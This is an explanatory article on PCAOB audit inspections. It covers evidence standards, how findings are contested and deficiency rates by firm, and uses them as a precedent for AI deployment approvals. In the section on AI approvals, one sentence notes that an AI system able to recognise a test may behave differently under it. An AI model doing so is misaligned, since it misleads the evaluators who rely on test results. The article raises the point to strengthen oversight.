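# How often signed audit opinions lack sufficient evidence: PCAOB inspection rates and their use for AI deployment approvals

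## What an audit opinion claims and who checks it

An audit opinion is a signed statement in which an accounting firm says whether a company's accounts meet the required standard. Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must file one with their annual accounts, and investors rely on it because they cannot inspect the books themselves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects a sample of finished audits each year and publishes how many opinions the firms signed without sufficient evidence. Its staff put the share at 46% of inspected audits in 2023 and estimated it at 39% in 2024. The PCAOB's two decades of inspections are a useful precedent for decisions to release AI systems, which also end in a signature and rest on evidence prepared by the party being judged.

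### Who prepares, who tests and who signs

Management prepares the company's accounts. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB standard on auditors' general duties, management remains responsible for the accounts and the auditor expresses an opinion on them. The audit committee, a group of the company's own directors, hires the audit firm, and the company pays it. To counter the influence of that fee, the PCAOB requires the auditor to be independent "both in fact and in appearance," so a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would have to regard the auditor as capable of impartial judgment.

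A single engagement partner leads the audit and is responsible for it. The partner must determine that the audit team planned and performed enough work, and that the evidence supports the significant judgments behind the report. The auditor may give an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations, only after obtaining that evidence. An auditor who cannot get it must either disclaim, which means stating that no opinion is possible, or withdraw from the audit. A partner who signs an unqualified opinion without the evidence breaks the standard even if the accounts later prove sound.

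A signed audit opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance, without attaching a percentage to it. An audit can't provide certainty because auditors test samples of transactions, many figures in the accounts are estimates about the future, and a determined fraudster can forge documents that an auditor isn't trained to authenticate. Grant Thornton, one of the six largest US audit firms, objected to the draft of AS 1000 partly because it feared the wording would widen the "expectations gap" between the assurance investors think they are getting and the assurance an audit can give.

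### Evidence, materiality and controls

Before signing an opinion, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The auditor should gather more evidence for riskier items. Better evidence needs less corroboration, but more of the same kind of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company than from inside it, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. Answers from the company's staff are never sufficient evidence by themselves.

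An error matters to an audit opinion if it is material. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its definition from the Supreme Court, which held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Auditors need a number to plan their tests, so the PCAOB requires them to set a dollar amount for the financial statements as a whole. They then set a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts, because several small errors can add up to a large one. Some matters, such as deals between the company and its insiders, call for a lower threshold whatever their size in dollars.

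Many companies also need their auditor's opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's policy body, describes ICFR as the controls that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable and follow US accounting rules. A typical control stops one employee from both preparing and posting a ledger entry without anyone's approval. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough to let a material error through. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ICFR is not effective if it has even one. A material weakness can exist while the accounts are correct, because the flaw may not have let an error through yet.

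The ICFR opinion is required mainly for larger companies. Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status* puts the current threshold at a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million, with exceptions. Of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2024, 59% included an ICFR opinion. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, proposed raising the main threshold to $2 billion and exempting newer public companies for five years. By the SEC's estimate, which Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports, about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold, though they make up only about 6.5% of total public float. In a letter to the SEC opposing the plan, George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, accepts that the present categories need simplifying but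 objects to making exemption the permanent default (Georgiev 2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal, many audits that now include two opinions will include only one, which gives inspectors less to find deficient and would make later deficiency rates hard to compare with today's.

### How an auditor supports a revenue figure

Suppose a maker of industrial pumps reports revenue of $400 million, and its auditor sets materiality at $4 million for the accounts as a whole and tolerable misstatement at $2.5 million for revenue. Management makes several claims by publishing the revenue figure. Auditors call these claims assertions, and each needs its own test.

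One claim is that the sales happened. The auditor draws a sample of invoices from the sales ledger, matches each to a customer's order, a shipping record and a payment, and writes directly to some customers to ask what they owe. Another claim is that the ledger includes every sale. To test this, the auditor starts from the shipping records and looks for matching ledger entries, because a sample drawn from the ledger cannot include a missing sale. A third claim is that the company recorded the right amounts in the right years. If it sells a pump with three years of servicing, part of the price belongs to later years, so the auditor reads the contract and recalculates the split.

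All this depends on lists that the company's own software generated. Before relying on a list, the auditor has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that. How the auditor chooses items to check also limits what they may conclude. Checking the 30 largest invoices may cover a good part of the money, but the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to project the result onto the thousands of invoices left unchecked. To draw a conclusion about those, the auditor needs a representative sample of them.

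Revenue heads the list of problem areas in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Some audit teams did not ask customers to confirm their unpaid bills and did not document why they could skip that step. In other audits, the team used software to analyze how revenue moved with other figures, noticed that some of the data was unrelated to revenue, and did not work out how this affected the test. If the pump-maker's auditor had made either mistake, the $400 million in revenue might still be exactly right, but the auditor would have had no adequate basis for approving it.

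### Three failures that are easy to confuse

An audit can be part of three different failures, and public discussion often runs them together.

The accounts can be wrong, which is management's failure. The auditor may well catch the error, and then either the company corrects the figures before publication or the auditor withholds approval.

The opinion can be wrong. Here the auditor approved accounts or controls that were in fact materially flawed.

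The opinion can be unsupported. Here the auditor signed without sufficient appropriate evidence, whatever the true state of the accounts.

An audit opinion can be correct but unsupported, or wrong but supported, because its correctness depends on the company's books and its support depends on the auditor's work up to the moment of signing. The table shows how this applies to an unqualified opinion on a company's accounts.

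| | Accounts are free of material misstatement | Accounts are materially misstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor had sufficient evidence** | Correct and supported: the audit worked as intended | Wrong but supported: for example, a well-hidden fraud survived a proper audit |
| **Auditor lacked sufficient evidence** | Correct but unsupported: the auditor was lucky in the client | Wrong and unsupported: the missing work might have exposed the error |

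Reasonable assurance allows for some opinions that are wrong but supported, but not for unsupported opinions (the bottom row). An unsupported opinion counts as a failure even when it is correct. Suppose an auditor has 100 clients, 97 of which keep sound books, and signs all 100 opinions without opening a file. Then 97 opinions will be correct, but all 100 will be unsupported. An investor who sees the signature learns nothing that management had not already claimed, and cannot use it to tell the three bad companies from the rest.

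The PCAOB's published findings concern the bottom row of the table, where the auditor lacked sufficient evidence. A Part I.A finding, named after the part of the inspection report that lists it, means that inspectors concluded the firm had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence when it signed. The PCAOB adds that such a finding does not necessarily mean that the accounts are misstated or the controls ineffective. Firms often do more work afterwards, which may confirm the opinion or may uncover an error that the company then has to correct in public. The audit profession makes the same distinction. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) correctly stresses that a deficiency need not mean that investors received inaccurate information, which is the question the table's columns cover. The PCAOB's staff put more weight on the missing evidence, stressing that at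 the time of signing the opinion "could not be relied upon as providing reasonable assurance".

### Why the PCAOB exists and how often it inspects

Until 2002 the audit profession largely checked itself. Its professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the auditing standards and ran a peer review program in which audit firms reviewed one another's work. The reviewers were competitors who would be reviewed in turn, which gave them little reason to be strict. Then two very large companies collapsed within a year. Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, disclosed in June 2002 that it had booked billions of dollars of running costs as investments. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, had approved the accounts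 of both, and peer review had given investors no warning.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, whose stated aim was to protect investors by "improving the accuracy and reliability of corporate disclosures". The first part of the Act set up the PCAOB and gave it the power to register, inspect and discipline audit firms and to write standards. For most of its history, the PCAOB judged audits partly against rules that auditors had written. It adopted the AICPA's basic standards on an interim basis in 2003 and replaced them only two decades later, with AS 1000, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

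Under the part of the Act in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The PCAOB may change this schedule by rule.

In 2024 the group of firms inspected annually consisted of the six US firms that belong to global networks and eight others. The four largest (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audited companies that made up about 80% of the market value of those listed on exchanges. Inspectors visited 171 firms that year and reviewed portions of more than 800 audits. Even when a firm is inspected every year, inspectors review only parts of some of its audits, and the firm has no say in which audits or parts they choose. They review an audit after its opinion has reached investors, so they can't stop an unsupported opinion from being issued.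 At most, they can expose it and make another less likely. In June, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had set out plans to revamp the inspection program, so it may soon change.

### The deployment approval as a counterpart

A deployment approval is a developer's recorded decision that an AI system is safe enough to release or to use internally. Its approval file is the evidence and reasoning the decision was based on when it was signed: results of tests for dangerous abilities, reports from people who tried to make the system misbehave, descriptions of safeguards, and an argument that, taken together, these show the risk is acceptable.

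An AI deployment approval resembles an audit in that the developer produces most of the test results that the approver examines, just as a company's management produces the figures that its auditor examines. But a separate firm signs an audit opinion, even if that firm's independence is imperfect. The company that builds an AI system may also design the tests, run them and sign the approval. Rules and outside reviews vary by place and by developer.

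AI systems now also do a growing part of this work. They can write test questions, grade the answers, search records of a system's behavior and draft the summary that the approver reads. Auditing standards do not cover such evidence, but some of their cautions still apply. An AI system can run 100,000 test conversations overnight, but that volume does not fix a badly designed test. The PCAOB warns that people may perform a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, and an AI system that can recognize a test may also behave differently. For tests of a company's controls, the PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. Accountants have not had to decide whether one of a developer's models is objective enough to grade another.

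Audit opinions are an imperfect analogy for AI deployment approvals. Financial accounts mostly describe a past year, and detailed accounting rules define what counts as correct. An approval is a forecast of how a system will behave with users its developers have not met, and there is no agreed threshold, equivalent to materiality in auditing, for how much harm would make the forecast wrong.

Even so, the three failures remain distinct. An AI system can be unsafe, an approval can be wrong because it let an unsafe system through, and an approval can be unsupported because the file did not justify the decision when someone signed it. A release without incident does not show that the approval was supported, just as accurate accounts do not show that the auditor did the work. How often do people sign deployment approvals without sufficient evidence, and how would anyone know?

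## How an inspection turns an audit file into a finding

The PCAOB reads the audit file to find out whether the auditor had enough evidence when signing. An inspector who sees a gap raises it with the audit firm, which can contest it in conversation, in a written reply to the inspectors, in a response to the draft report and finally before the SEC. Outsiders normally learn of a finding only when the PCAOB publishes its report, and they rarely hear of suspected deficiencies that were dropped before then.

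| Step | Who can drop or change the finding | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file, interviews and discussion | The inspection team | Nothing |
| Comment form, written reply and internal review | The PCAOB, after reading the firm's reply | Nothing about the individual audit |
| Draft report, with 30 days for the firm to respond | The Board | The firm's response, printed with the final report, minus any confidential parts |
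| Final report, with 30 days for the firm to ask for SEC review | The SEC, if it accepts the case | The report, usually with the challenged passages blacked out |
| SEC decision | The SEC | A new version of the report, or the old one with the gaps still in it |

### Choosing what to read

Inspectors choose audits partly by risk and partly at random. Sarbanes-Oxley lets them choose an audit even if it is the subject of a lawsuit (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). Within each audit, they prefer to focus on areas that are large, complex or at higher risk of material error, and on areas where auditors have often gone wrong before.

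The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) illustrates the mix of work that inspectors examine. They reviewed parts of 64 PwC audits, mostly for financial years ending in 2024. Revenue was a focus area in 49 of them, business combinations in 15 and inventory in 12. A separate target team picked four of the 64 audits to examine current topics, including work that PwC had outsourced to offshore service centers.

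The choice of focus areas limits what an inspection can find. If inspectors review only the revenue work in an audit, they will probably miss a weakness in the inventory work. The PCAOB therefore warns that its findings are not an assessment of all the work on the audits it reviewed, let alone of all the firm's audits.

### What the file has to show

Inspectors judge the audit from its workpapers, the auditor's record of the tests, the evidence and the conclusions. Under *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the workpapers what the team did and concluded, when it did the work, and who performed and reviewed it. "Experienced" includes having studied the company's industry. The PCAOB took the idea for this requirement from the US General Accounting Office's standard for government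 audits.

An audit file has to be detailed enough for someone else to identify the items tested. An auditor who checks every 40th sales invoice, for example, has to record the starting invoice and the interval. The team must also keep significant information that contradicts its final conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. Without these rules, a team could leave contrary evidence and disagreements out of the file, and an inspector would find only the evidence that supported the opinion.

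After releasing the opinion, the auditor has 14 days to assemble the final file. The limit used to be 45 days, as the Federal Register notes. For the largest firms, the shorter limit applies to financial years that began on or after December 15, 2024, so most of the PwC audits in the 2025 inspection still fell under the 45-day limit. Once the file is closed, the auditor may add to it but may not delete anything, and each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. This lets an inspector distinguish evidence the team had when it signed from a memo someone wrote after the inspectors contacted the firm.

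If an auditor did the work but didn't write it down, AS 1215 requires the firm to show with "persuasive other evidence" that the work took place. An oral explanation alone does not qualify. Suppose the pump-maker's auditor telephoned ten customers about their unpaid bills and kept no record of the calls. When inspectors ask about the gap a year later, the auditor's recollection won't be enough, but emails in which the customers confirmed what they had said might be. If the firm can prove the calls, it still has a documentation failure, but it had the evidence for its opinion. If it can't, it has to treat the audit as deficient.

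Inspectors may therefore conclude that an auditor lacked evidence the auditor did collect. This is hard on honest auditors who keep poor notes, but a weaker rule would let firms fill any gap from memory. Inspectors could not check those explanations, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

### From a doubt to a comment form

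Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors read the workpapers for each focus area and interview members of the audit team. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm before raising it formally, and the firm may point them to other documents. The matter can end there if, for example, a test that seemed to be missing is in another part of the file. If the inspectors still suspect a deficiency, they send the firm a comment form, and the firm may reply in writing.

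King & Spalding, a law firm that defends auditors, advises them in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) to dispute a comment form if they may want to dispute the resulting finding later, so that their record is consistent. The file can often settle disputes about facts, such as whether the audit team tested a particular list. It is harder to settle whether 25 invoices were enough, because the standard on audit evidence gives no number and both sides are exercising judgment.

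The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in the report. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel for 12 years, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that difficult cases may need several exchanges with the firm, further legal analysis by the PCAOB's lawyers and perhaps a consultation with the SEC's chief accountant.

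The PCAOB does not publish comment forms or the replies to them, but they can still affect the published statistics. The PCAOB staff's estimate of the overall deficiency rate for 2024, 39%, included audits with issued or expected comment forms that might lead to Part I.A findings. Some inspection results were not yet final, so the estimate partly counted suspected deficiencies that firms could still contest. The rates for the six global network firms were based on completed reports.

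### The Board's decision and SEC review

The firm next receives a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to respond. It can object to any finding for any reason, and the Board, the PCAOB's governing members, can change any part of the draft. A firm can challenge a finding much more easily at this stage than at the SEC, which can overturn one only on narrow grounds. To preserve its right to SEC review, the firm must first object to the Board in writing, unless the finding first appears in the final report.

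The PCAOB prints the firm's response as an appendix to the final inspection report, leaving out only what it has agreed to keep confidential. Kramer therefore goes too far in describing everything about the inspection process, including firms' responses, as nonpublic. The draft report does stay secret, so if the Board removes a finding, outside readers have no earlier version to compare with the published one.

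Once the Board issues the final report, the firm can ask the SEC to review it under section 104(h) of Sarbanes-Oxley and the SEC's Rule 140. Under the deadlines King & Spalding describes, the firm has 30 days to ask, and the SEC has another 30 to decide whether to take the case. If it does, the PCAOB has 15 days to reply, and the SEC must rule within 75 days of accepting. The review should end within about 135 days of the final report, though the SEC can extend the time for good cause.

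The SEC may reject or modify a finding if it is "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the Act. In American administrative law, a reviewer applying the "arbitrary and capricious" test usually asks whether the decision had a reasonable basis, not whether the reviewer would have made the same decision. Two SEC officials called the test a "high hurdle" at a conference in May 2026. According to Kramer, the SEC's chief accountant can rule on requests for review under delegated authority, so the commissioners need not vote on them.

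A timely request for SEC review delays publication of the disputed passages. The PCAOB publishes the rest of the report with redactions unless the SEC decides otherwise, and these redactions are almost the only public trace of a challenge. They reveal little about the outcome, as cases collected by King & Spalding show. The PCAOB later released the full text of its reports on Fiondella, Milone & LaSaracina and on TAAD, which could mean that the SEC upheld the findings or that it had them revised first. In a report on Mancera, the PCAOB changed the label from "pending" SEC review to redacted under the SEC's rule, and King & Spalding infers that Mancera won. A September 2025 report on GreerWalker still had its original redactions in July 2026, well past the usual time limit. King & Spalding thinks GreerWalker probably won too, but an extended review would look the same to the public.

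The law firm suggests that audit firms ask the SEC to order the PCAOB to delete any sign of a redaction, because clients might otherwise ask what the missing finding was. If the SEC agreed, readers could no longer tell that a finding had existed. Kramer suspects that the Board or the SEC removed findings from the Big Four reports published in August 2026, though he concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

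Companies that hire auditors can learn more than investors can, because an audit firm is free to tell a client's audit committee about nonpublic findings. Kramer suggests that committees ask how the draft and final reports differed and request the comment forms for any finding dropped from the final report. His account doesn't suggest that a firm must hand them over, but the committee can consider a refusal when deciding whether to keep the auditor.

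### What the published report contains

Part I of an inspection report covers problems in individual audits. Part I.A lists the audits with unsupported opinions. The PCAOB identifies each company by a letter, such as "Issuer A," and usually by industry, but not by name.

The PCAOB sorts the Part I.A audits into three groups: incorrect opinion, multiple deficiencies and single deficiency. An audit goes into the "incorrect opinion" group only if a deficiency identified in connection with the inspection led to a correction of the accounts or the opinion on controls. If the company discovers the error on its own, the audit stays in one of the other groups. The group's size therefore understates how many of the inspected opinions proved wrong.

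Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards and rules. In PwC's 2025 inspection, they concerned, for example, what the firm told audit committees and wrote in its audit report. The PCAOB did not conclude that these breaches left an opinion unsupported, and they do not count toward the deficiency rate.

Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules. For PwC, the common ones included unpaid fees, financial relationships and services that needed the audit committee's approval in advance. Inspectors find some of these breaches, and firms report others from their own monitoring. A long list may therefore mean that a firm has many breaches or that it is good at catching them. The PCAOB says a breach does not necessarily mean the auditor lacked objectivity.

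Part II covers the firm's system of quality control. Inspectors look at how the firm pays and promotes partners, accepts clients, uses the work of foreign affiliates and checks its own audits. They may compare their findings with what the firm's internal inspectors found in the same audit. They also look for mistakes that several teams have made, which may point to a flaw in the firm's training or audit manual. A finding about an individual audit in Part I does not imply a criticism of the firm's system in Part II.

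The law keeps the criticism in Part II secret at first. If the firm fixes the problem to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the criticism never becomes public. The PCAOB's staff have used five criteria to judge the fix, starting with whether it changes the quality control system that was in place when the problem arose. If the Board decides the firm has failed, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC to review that decision. If the firm doesn't ask, the Board publishes the criticism. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB added such criticism to two earlier reports.

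This gives firms a strong incentive to fix their systems. It also means investors cannot tell whether an empty Part II means that inspectors found nothing, that the firm solved the problem or that the 12 months are not yet over. The secrecy may soon matter more. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the PCAOB's chair plans to focus inspections less on individual files and more on quality control. Under the present rules, that would probably move some of what inspectors learn from the public part of the report to the part that starts out secret.

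Nothing in the report establishes that the firm broke the law or deserves a penalty. Inspectors can refer serious findings to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the SEC, either of which must then make its own case.

### One finding from PwC's 2025 inspection

Six of the 64 PwC audits appeared in Part I.A. One of them concerned a business combination, the purchase of one company by another. The buyer must estimate the value of each acquired asset at the time of purchase, including assets with no market price, such as customer relationships. It records the rest of the price as goodwill. The split affects later profits because the buyer writes off customer relationships over several years but keeps goodwill at its original value unless it loses value.

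After PwC signed its opinion, inspectors chose the business combination as a focus area and concluded that PwC had done insufficient work on the valuation of the acquired assets. In a summary that also covers a similar case from 2023, the PCAOB attributes the deficiencies to both substantive testing (checking the figures themselves) and testing of the controls over those figures. On that description, the finding affected both of PwC's opinions, because the opinion on the accounts relies on substantive testing and the ICFR opinion relies on testing of controls.

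Suppose a buyer values an acquired company's customer relationships at $300 million, assuming that 90% of customers stay each year. At that rate, a customer stays for about ten years on average. If the rate were 80%, the average would fall to five years and the relationships would be worth far less. The audit team should therefore compare the assumption with the acquired company's past records and check that those records are complete. If it accepts the 90% because a manager says it is reasonable, it has not done enough substantive testing.

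The control might be that the buyer's finance director reviews the valuation. The director's signature shows that they approved the figure, but not what they examined. To rely on the review, the auditor also needs evidence of which assumptions the director challenged and how the staff answered.

In the real case, the finding remained after the discussion with PwC, the comment form and the Board's decision. The PCAOB dated the report June 12, 2026, and posted it on August 13 with its reports on the other five global network firms. PwC's arguments at the comment-form stage are not public. Kramer found no redacted version of the report on the PCAOB's website, which suggests that PwC did not take any finding to the SEC, although the SEC could have told the PCAOB not to post one.

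### What the firm must do after a finding

The firm can start correcting the audit before the inspection report is published, and may have finished by then. AS 2901 governs how the firm addresses gaps in the auditor's work, and AS 2905 governs how it responds to facts that the auditor learns after signing and that might have changed the opinion.

The old version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, "Consideration of Omitted Procedures After the Report Date," applies until December 15, 2026, when a new version replaces it. The old version covers an auditor who realizes after signing that the team left out a necessary test. The auditor must assess how much the omission matters. If it undermines the opinion and people are still relying on that opinion, the auditor must promptly carry out the test or get the evidence another way.

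The new version of AS 2901, "Responding to Engagement Deficiencies After Issuance of the Auditor's Report," replaces the old one entirely. Its title no longer refers only to omitted procedures, and it has its own section on documenting the response. The PCAOB made a parallel change to its standard for *Examination Engagements Regarding Compliance Reports of Brokers and Dealers*. Under that standard, an auditor who has identified a deficiency should act on it unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report.

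The PCAOB planned to introduce the new AS 2901 in December 2025 but postponed it for a year, along with QC 1000, its new standard on firms' quality control (Federal Register, 2025). The PCAOB amended QC 1000 and its reporting rules in September 2026. The SEC approved those changes in November without moving the start date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*).

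Suppose that, after a finding, the hypothetical buyer's auditor obtains the customer records, and they show that 90% of customers do stay each year. The opinion now has the support it lacked, but the Part I.A finding still stands. The auditor adds the new records to the file and notes the date of the addition.

If the records show 80%, AS 2905 applies. The auditor must find out whether the error would have changed the opinion and whether investors are still relying on that opinion. If both are true, the auditor must press the company to correct its accounts and tell investors. If the company refuses, the auditor must act without it to stop people relying on the opinion, including by notifying regulators.

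The PCAOB checks a sample of these repairs. If a firm does not take appropriate action, the PCAOB may criticize its quality control or begin a disciplinary case.

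## Deficiency rates by firm and year

The PCAOB's deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding, so an audit with five findings counts once. Across all inspected firms, the rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 23% in 2025. The Big Four's rate was lower but also rose and then fell.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
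| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The rates up to 2023 come from *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025). The later rates come from the PCAOB staff's "Staff Update on 2025 Inspections of Public Company Audits", published on October 22, 2026 (PCAOB, *All Auditor Updates*). In 2025, the staff inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

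The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8% in 2025, its lowest in these six years. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions on the CLS Blue Sky Blog whether better auditing explains the fall.

### The six US global network firms

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports three years of results for each of the six firms. Each cell below gives the number of audits with a Part I.A finding, the number inspected and the resulting rate.

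| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four together** | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
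| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| **All six together** | 99 of 287 (34%) | 81 of 312 (26%) | 39 of 312 (13%) |

For EY in 2023, and for Deloitte, EY and KPMG in 2025, Ho and Flook give the deficiency rate and the number of audits inspected but not the number with findings. In each case, only one whole number of audits with findings fits the rate. The totals match the combined rates the PCAOB published, and PwC's count of six audits with findings out of 64 matches its inspection report.

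All six firms improved in both years, but the size of the improvement depends on the starting year. EY's rate was 46% in 2022, an all-time high according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, and has fallen by about nine-tenths in three years. EY calls the 2025 result its best ever and credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PwC's rate was 9% in 2022, doubled the next year and has now returned to 9%. Grant Thornton's was 31% in 2022, slightly lower than its 33% in 2025. Deloitte's 5% is slightly higher than its 2020 rate of 4%, when inspectors found two deficient audits among the 53 they reviewed.

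The Big Four's deficiency rates have also converged. In 2022 they ranged from 9% at PwC to 46% at EY, so the combined rate of 26% was a poor estimate for either firm. In 2025 they ranged from 5% to 13%.

BDO and Grant Thornton still have much higher deficiency rates than the Big Four. They accounted for 56 of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms in 2025, but for 19 of the 39 with findings. Part of the gap could arise because inspectors review different parts of audits at different firms. Revenue allows a closer comparison, since it was the most common focus area at all six. Inspectors found revenue deficiencies in 8 of the 185 Big Four audits where they examined it (4%), and in 8 of 42 at BDO and Grant Thornton (19%). The choice of focus areas therefore can't explain the whole gap, although the two smaller firms may have clients whose revenue is harder to audit. Their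 rates are also based on few audits, so one more deficient audit would have raised Grant Thornton's rate by almost four percentage points.

Revenue was the most common focus area, but it did not account for most of the findings at every firm. Of KPMG's eight deficient audits in 2025, inspectors found a revenue deficiency in only one and an inventory deficiency in two. All three of Deloitte's deficient audits had a revenue deficiency.

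### The spread across all firms

The PCAOB sorts the other firms by country, network and how often it inspects them. Firms outside the six large networks had much higher rates than the Big Four in every year shown. For 2024, the table gives both the estimate that PCAOB staff published in March 2025 and the figure in their October 2026 update.

| Category | 2023 | 2024, first estimate | 2024, later figure | 2025 |
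|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six US global network firms | 34% | 26% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 52% | 18% |
| US firms inspected at least every three years | 65% | 56% | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the six networks | 35% | 26% | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 81% | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | 38% | 23% |

The first row was already final in March 2025.

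The largest fall in 2025 was among the US firms outside the Big Four that the PCAOB inspects every year, whose rate dropped from 52% to 18%. Subtracting the six network firms from the totals gives a rate for all other firms of about 53% in 2023, 46% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Any explanation of the fall has to cover these firms too.

The exception is the non-US members of the global networks, whose rate rose from 24% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. These firms audit companies that are subject to US reporting rules, often from offices in the company's home country. They share a brand with the six US firms, and the same regulator inspects them. Their rate was slightly lower than that of their US counterparts in 2024 but twice as high in 2025.

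The all-firm rate depends partly on how many audits inspectors select from each group of firms, because the groups have very different deficiency rates. The six US network firms, which have low rates, accounted for 36% of inspected audits in 2023 and 40% in 2025. If their share had stayed at 36%, the all-firm rate for 2025 would have been less than one percentage point higher.

The mix of firms inspected matters more to anyone judging how well auditors protect investors' money. The Big Four audit about 80% of the US stock market by value but accounted for only a third of the audits inspected in 2025. An investor in a broad index fund therefore depends mostly on firms whose combined deficiency rate was 8%. An investor in very small companies is more likely to depend on an auditor from a group with a rate of 32% or 58%.

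### Why years and categories don't line up

The PCAOB labels its results by the year of inspection, which is normally one year later than the accounts. Its 2024 inspections mainly covered 2023 accounts, on which auditors had signed opinions in early 2024. Suppose the pump-maker's auditor signs an opinion on the 2024 accounts in February 2025. Inspectors read the file that summer, the finding appears in the firm's report in August 2026, and it enters the published total for 2025 in October 2026. By then the auditor has signed the opinion on the 2025 accounts and is planning the audit of the 2026 accounts.

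This lag matters when linking the rates to events. PCAOB staff say deficiency rates rose coming out of the pandemic. If the same lag applied in 2020, that year's 29% rate mostly covers audits of 2019 accounts, which auditors largely finished before or just as offices closed. The first full year of remote work would show up in the 2021 inspections.

Most inspections take place within seven months of the audit report. Those that start more than 300 days after it mainly involve non-US firms with a single public company audit, or older audits that the PCAOB picks so that firms can't predict its choices.

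The time from inspection to publication also varies. The PCAOB published the six US network firms' 2023 inspection reports in August 2024 and their 2024 reports in March 2025. The next set came out in August 2026, so for 17 months the newest public results for these firms covered audits of 2023 accounts.

Early totals can change. In March 2025 the staff estimated the all-firm rate for 2024 at 39%, and Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) repeated that figure in July. The staff later revised the rate to 38%, lowering their estimates for smaller US firms and for non-US network members by two or three points and leaving the other two estimates unchanged. The decreases are consistent with the method, since the first estimate counted some suspected deficiencies that firms could still contest. The 2025 total will probably change less because it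 came out almost ten months after the inspection year ended, compared with three months for the first 2024 estimate.

Some differences between publications are mistakes. In its update on the 2023 inspections, the PCAOB gave the rate for annually inspected US firms outside the six networks as 51%, which was the 2022 figure. The correct rate was 53%. The error made the rate appear to rise slightly to 52% in 2024, when it had actually fallen slightly.

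The PCAOB's categories also differ between publications. Its headline results of March 2025 combined US and non-US firms that it inspects every three years and that belong to none of the six networks, with a joint rate of 61% for 2024. The October 2026 figures separate the two groups. The rate for US firms fell from 53% to 32%, or 21 points, but comparing the earlier combined rate with the new US rate would suggest a fall of 29 points.

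The PCAOB calls firms outside the six networks "non-affiliated", which is also confusing because the term includes firms that belong to other international networks. RSM US, for example, is a member of RSM International but counts as non-affiliated.

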